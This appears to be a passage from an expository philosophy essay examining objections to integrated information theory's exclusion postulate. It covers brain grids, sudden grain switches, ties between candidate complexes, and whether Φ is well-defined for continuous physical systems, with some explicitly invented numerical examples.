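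Mørch applies this to split-brain patients, who have damage to the fibers between their hemispheres and may have two streams of consciousness. The theory implies that if someone repaired the fibers, the two streams would at some point be replaced by one, even if nothing inside either hemisphere had changed yet. She also imagines connecting more and more brains in a grid. Each brain's integrated information stays the same while the grid's slowly rises. When the grid's value exceeds that of each brain, perhaps when the trillionth brain is connected, every brain instantly loses its separate consciousness, including distant brains that the new connection has not affected.

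The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had raised similar cases earlier. In *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts* (2012), he suggested that an election with enough ballot measures could integrate so much information that the voters would lose consciousness. He returned to the subject in a July 2014 blog post, *Tononi's Exclusion Postulate Would Make Consciousness (Nearly) Irrelevant*. If people could lose consciousness and still act and speak as before, consciousness would seem to have very little effect on what they did.

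The election is a weak example under version 4.0. Votes affect the count, but the count doesn't affect the votes, so the electorate and the count together have no φ_s. Schwitzgebel also suggested that a tiny conscious organism could make you unconscious by becoming part of your brain. Under the current rules, you would probably lose only the organism's contribution, because the rest of your brain could still form a complex.

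Mørch's grid is harder to dismiss. Tononi told her that if the connections had any noise, adding more brains would eventually stop raising the grid's integrated information. The version 4.0 formula supports this claim because it multiplies each loss by the probability of the specified state. If each of 1,000 elements has a 0.99 chance of entering its most likely next state, the chance that they all do is about 0.00004. However, coarser units can be more reliable, so a group might still have more integrated information than a brain at some coarser grain. Mørch adds that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that a noisy grid could have more integrated information than its elements if they were conscious but simpler than brains.

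A better reply is to accept the dependence but deny that it contradicts the theory. According to Barrett and colleagues, the intrinsicality axiom can mean that consciousness doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view, even if it depends on outside matter. Mørch also thinks the axiom, which says that experience exists "for itself", allows this dependence. On this reading the theory is consistent, but its implication about A and B is just as surprising.

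Dropping the exclusion postulate would not remove all dependence on surroundings, because φ_s depends on the background. Suppose B copies A, A turns on only if B and an outside unit C are both on, and C never changes. If A and B are off, they stay off whatever state C is in. But the pair has a φ_s of 2 if C is on and zero if C is off, because B can affect A only when C is on. Mørch makes this point about Φ in version 3.0 of the theory.

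Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness faces a similar difficulty. Three claims are hard to combine:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems don't overlap.
- More fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

In global workspace theory, for example, if we ignore one neuron in a workspace, the remaining neurons probably still form a workspace, so a single brain contains a huge number of overlapping ones. Saying that only the largest is conscious would again make consciousness depend on a property that is not intrinsic.

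Chalmers's rule has no competition between systems, so wiring A and B to other gates can't end their experience merely by creating a stronger candidate. But he has to accept overlap between conscious systems, perhaps a great deal of it. A brain without one of its neurons has almost the same organization as the whole brain. If a separate brain with that smaller organization would be conscious, the principle seems to imply that the smaller system inside the whole brain is conscious too.

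Another way to prevent overlap is to favor the parts over the whole. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argued that materialists should probably accept that a country can have its own stream of consciousness. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, answered with an anti-nesting principle, under which a group isn't conscious if it contains conscious parts, such as people, that stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. This principle prevents a country from making its people lose consciousness by becoming more integrated. It is also compatible with consciousness being intrinsic, because the group's consciousness depends on its own parts.

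Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that Kammerer's principle may not rule out consciousness in groups that actually exist. Mørch describes a problem with a simpler rule, on which the smallest candidate is always the conscious one. A child's growing brain would still contain the small system that first made the child conscious. That system would remain the conscious one, so the child's consciousness could not grow with the brain.

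Mørch prefers to give up the third claim. She suggests a law of nature under which the simple experiences of a system's parts fuse into one when the system reaches the maximum. An intrinsic property can have an extrinsic cause, so the resulting experience could still be intrinsic. Her proposal requires Russellian monism, the view that experience or something like it underlies physical properties. But she argues in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* that IIT conflicts with the version of this view on which experience is everywhere, mainly because of coarse-graining. Resolving the conflict might require changing the exclusion postulate or the rule for choosing a grain.

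The problem of surroundings depends, in the first example, on letting the largest value decide between overlapping systems and, in the second, on how the formula treats the background. Having a single grain doesn't cause the problem, because the gates in both examples are at the finest grain, and fixing that grain in advance would give the same results.

### Sudden changes of grain

When two grains have almost the same φ_s, a tiny physical change can determine which has the larger value. Suppose we can describe a piece of brain tissue as eight fine units or four coarse ones, and the strength of a connection, *x*, gradually increases. In this invented example, φ_s is 3 − *x* at the fine grain and 2 + *x* at the coarse grain.

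| *x* | φ_s of the fine units (invented) | φ_s of the coarse units (invented) | Most distinctions the winner can specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.60 | 2.40 | 255 |
| 0.49 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 255 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 2.51 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 15 |

The highest φ_s changes smoothly, falling to 2.50 where the two lines cross and then rising again, but the structure with the highest value can change completely at that point. An experience with up to 255 distinctions could be replaced by one with at most 15 because *x* rose from 0.49 to 0.51. As Schwitzgebel points out, one value is either greater than another or it isn't, so the change has to happen at an exact point.

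The winning grain can change even if the connections stay the same, because φ_s depends on the current state. The two AND gates described earlier had different winning grains when they were both off and when they were both on. Barrett and colleagues note that the borders of conscious systems will typically shift as matter moves and interacts. A brain's grain might likewise change from moment to moment. How often this would happen depends on how close the values for different grains are, and nobody has calculated those values.

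Proponents could compare such a switch to water freezing. Liquid water and ice each have a quantity called free energy, and the form with less of it is stable. Both values vary smoothly with temperature, yet water's density changes abruptly when it freezes. So a rule that selects an extreme value can describe a sharp change in nature.

However, we can observe the molecules rearranging as water freezes. This takes time, and very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point. In the invented example, the tissue behaves almost identically on either side of the crossing point, and only the experience changes abruptly. In his dancing qualia argument, Chalmers objected to this kind of change. Proponents of the theory might reply that the structures on either side could be more alike than the number of distinctions suggests. To show this, they would need a way to compare experiences across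 grains.

The problem comes from using a maximum, so changing the formula would probably just move the point where one grain overtakes another. A rule that always chose the finest grain would avoid switches between grains, though borders could still change suddenly if φ_s decided them. Chalmers's rule avoids the problem because several grains can be fine enough at the same time. If the coarse description stopped determining the tissue's behavior when *x* reached 0.5, we could no longer use it, but the fine description would apply throughout, and a small change in what it described would not imply a sudden change in experience.

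### When two candidates tie

In the invented example, the two grains tie when *x* is exactly 0.5. Ties can also occur when we work out what a complex experiences, because each set of units can contribute only one cause and one effect to the structure, the most irreducible of each. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (Moon, 2019) examines what happens when several candidates are equally irreducible. Moon credits Krohn and Ostwald with first raising this problem systematically.

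In a simple case, two units, B and C, both copy a third unit, A. A's effect on B is just as irreducible as its effect on C. Under version 3.0, its effect on B and C together is no more irreducible than either one, because the weakest cut disconnects only one of them. The three candidates would give different structures, so the calculation doesn't determine what the experience is like. Moon argues that we can't keep all three. If a set of units contributed both red and blue to someone's visual experience, part of their visual field would be red and blue at once, which the exclusion axiom rules out.

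In *On the Non-uniqueness Problem in Integrated Information Theory* (2023), Hanson and Walker found that under version 3.0 the same system can often have both a Φ of zero and a positive Φ, depending on how someone resolves ties for the largest value. Version 3.0 therefore doesn't determine whether such a system has any experience.

Albantakis and colleagues removed some of these ties in version 4.0 by changing the cuts. Testing a single unit now requires cutting it off from all the units in the candidate effect. A's effect on B and C together then has a value of 2, while its effect on either one alone has a value of 1, so the theory selects the joint effect. When options still tie, the general approach is to keep the one that gives more integrated information. This is why the four OR gates had a φ_s of 12 instead of 3.

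That approach fails when the tied candidates are mirror images of each other. Suppose three units, A, B and C, stand in a row and are all in the same state, and B has exactly the same connections to A as to C. Let A and B together have a φ_s of 0.17. B and C must then have 0.17 too, and their structure must be just as rich. Suppose all three units together have 0.13, and each unit alone has less. (These values are also invented.)

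A complex must have more φ_s than any set that overlaps it, so neither of the tied pairs qualifies. If we apply this definition strictly, nothing in the row is conscious, because every other candidate overlaps a pair with a higher value. We could instead remove the tied pairs and choose the next-best candidate, which is the whole row. Mørch considers a rule of this kind and notes that it may seem very arbitrary. She also considers allowing overlapping experiences in these rare cases, or selecting the winner at random. Random selection would make sense only if the physical system caused the experience, but according to the theory, an experience is identical to a structure, and an identity can't be random.

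Exact ties between complexes are probably rare in nature, because they require exact symmetry and no two connections in a brain are perfectly alike. Ties can also arise in other theories. For instance, two overlapping workspaces could be equally large. But the result is almost as strange when the tie is broken. If B's connection to A became stronger than its connection to C by one part in a trillion, A and B would form the complex, and C would have no part in their experience.

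A better formula can remove ties like the one between A's possible effects, but ties between overlapping systems can arise under any rule that selects a maximum. Chalmers doesn't need a rule for breaking ties, because he allows a physical object to have more than one mind.

### Does every physical system have a value?

We can compare candidates only if each one has a definite Φ value. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems*, argue that many don't. The theory's examples use separate units that update in steps and have a finite number of states, and most physical systems aren't divided this way.

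Barrett and Mediano objected that the theory didn't determine how to measure the distance between states. Version 3.0 needed such a distance because it measured integration by how far apart two probability distributions were. Suppose two states differ by 3 in one unit and by 4 in another. The distance between them is 7 if we add the differences, 5 if we measure in a straight line and 4 if we take the larger difference. This objection no longer applies, because version 4.0 doesn't use distances between states and *Intrinsic units* allows only two-state units. But Barrett and Mediano also argued that for Φ to be a fundamental quantity, no other formula should fit the axioms. The revision by Mayner and colleagues suggests that proponents haven't yet narrowed the options to one formula.

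Their other two objections still matter, and a random walk illustrates both. A number, S, goes up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability. We describe it coarsely with a unit, X, which is on when S is above a threshold and off otherwise.

The chance that X stays on depends on its history. If X has just turned on, S must be one step above the threshold, so X has a 1/2 chance of staying on. If X then stays on for another step, S must be two steps above the threshold, so X is certain to stay on at the next step. The matrix therefore has no single correct entry for this probability, as with the earlier grouping by A alone. Barrett and Mediano point out that the theory takes the maximum over all grains, so one grain with this problem leaves the maximum undefined.

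Proponents can reply by appealing to what would happen if someone set the system to each of its possible states. To set X to "on", we would set S to every value above the threshold equally often and average the results, as we did for the macro unit α. X would then have one matrix, whatever its history. Barrett and Mediano agree that the states have to be equally likely. Using observed frequencies would make the result depend on what we happened to record, and the system might behave differently as soon as we stopped recording.

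This reply works if S has a limited number of values. Suppose *N* values are above the threshold and *N* are at or below it. X can turn off only from the lowest value above the threshold, so its chance of staying on is 1 − 1/(2*N*). If we treat X as a single unit, the earlier formulas give these results.

| *N* | Chance that X stays on | φ_s, version 4.0 | φ_s, revised measure |
|---|---|---|---|
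| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.439 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.880 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.007 |

The choice of *N* makes a large difference, and it affects the two measures in opposite ways. But a random walk has no limits, so *N* has no correct value, and we can't make infinitely many values equally likely. A neuron's membrane voltage poses a similar problem because it has no precise upper or lower limit. Barrett and Mediano considered treating all possible past histories as equally likely instead, but for a random walk the result doesn't converge as the histories get longer.

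The operational reply therefore depends on Tononi and Boly's assumption that there is a finest grain with a finite number of units. If the next state at that grain depends only on the present one, we can derive a matrix for every coarser grain by averaging. Barrett and colleagues respond that the most successful fundamental theories, including general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Space and time may be discrete at extremely small scales, but IIT's proponents haven't based their units on any theory of those scales.

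Even if there is a finest grain, the averaged matrix can be misleading. If *N* is 10, the matrix gives X a 0.95 chance of staying on, but its actual chance was 1/2 just after it turned on and 1 a step later. Proponents can accept this because they want to measure what a system could do from every state, not predict what it will do after a particular history.

Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the theory for fields, particularly the electromagnetic field that neurons produce, and using only the field's present state. The theory would then not require choosing time steps or defining probabilities. Barrett and Mediano add that it would not need to compare different grains either, so this part of the exclusion rule would be unnecessary. It would still need a rule for where one system ends and another begins. Nobody has yet produced the formula.

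Choosing an extreme value over all grains is sometimes well-defined. Barrett and Mediano mention Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how unpredictable a system is. It is the lowest number that no grain's value exceeds, and it is well-defined for a large class of systems. A similar measure might replace φ_s, but it might not select a single grain, because several grains or none could reach that number. For now, the objections from physics mainly affect the present formula and its assumption of discrete units.

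Chalmers's rule is less vulnerable to these objections because it requires only one description that is good enough. X would not qualify, since its present state doesn't determine the probabilities of its next one, but S would. The rule doesn't require making all states equally likely or comparing every possible grain. It does require dividing a system into parts with separate states, and a continuous field has no obvious parts. But any division that captured how the system's behavior came about would be enough, and Chalmers expects noise to make infinitely fine detail unnecessary.
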